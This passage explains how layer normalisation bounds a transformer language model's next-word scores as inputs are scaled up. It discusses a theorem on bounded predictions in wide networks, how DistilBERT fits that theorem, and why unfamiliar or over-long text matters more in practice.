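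Normalisation overrides both. In a common design, the model normalises the input to each attention or gated layer, adds the layer's output to a running vector, and normalises that vector again before computing the scores for the next word. With fixed weights, each layer can then add only a bounded amount, while the running vector contains the original input multiplied by t. For large t, almost only the direction of the original input remains after the last normalisation, and the scores approach those the model would give if it skipped all its attention and gated layers. The scores therefore have an upper limit, though a gap of 10 between the top two is enough to make the model nearly certain of the next word.

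Ziomek and colleagues prove the most general theorem. For a broad class of architectures that includes attention, the average prediction is bounded if the network starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation. The theorem covers only infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. DistilBERT has this form because it normalises its word vectors before the first attention layer. In the common design described above, the running vector bypasses the first normalisation, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Ziomek and colleagues also mention 2025 work in which large transformers did well with a scaled tanh in place of layer normalisation, and speculate that this works because tanh levels off in a similar way.

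The limit along a ray has little practical meaning for text. A language model looks up each word or word fragment in a fixed table of vectors, so a user can't make a word's vector ten times as large. A text can instead be unfamiliar, which Kang and colleagues tested with DistilBERT, or longer than any in training. Aguilar and colleagues' tests of sequence models showed that the way a model encodes positions matters a great deal for handling longer inputs.
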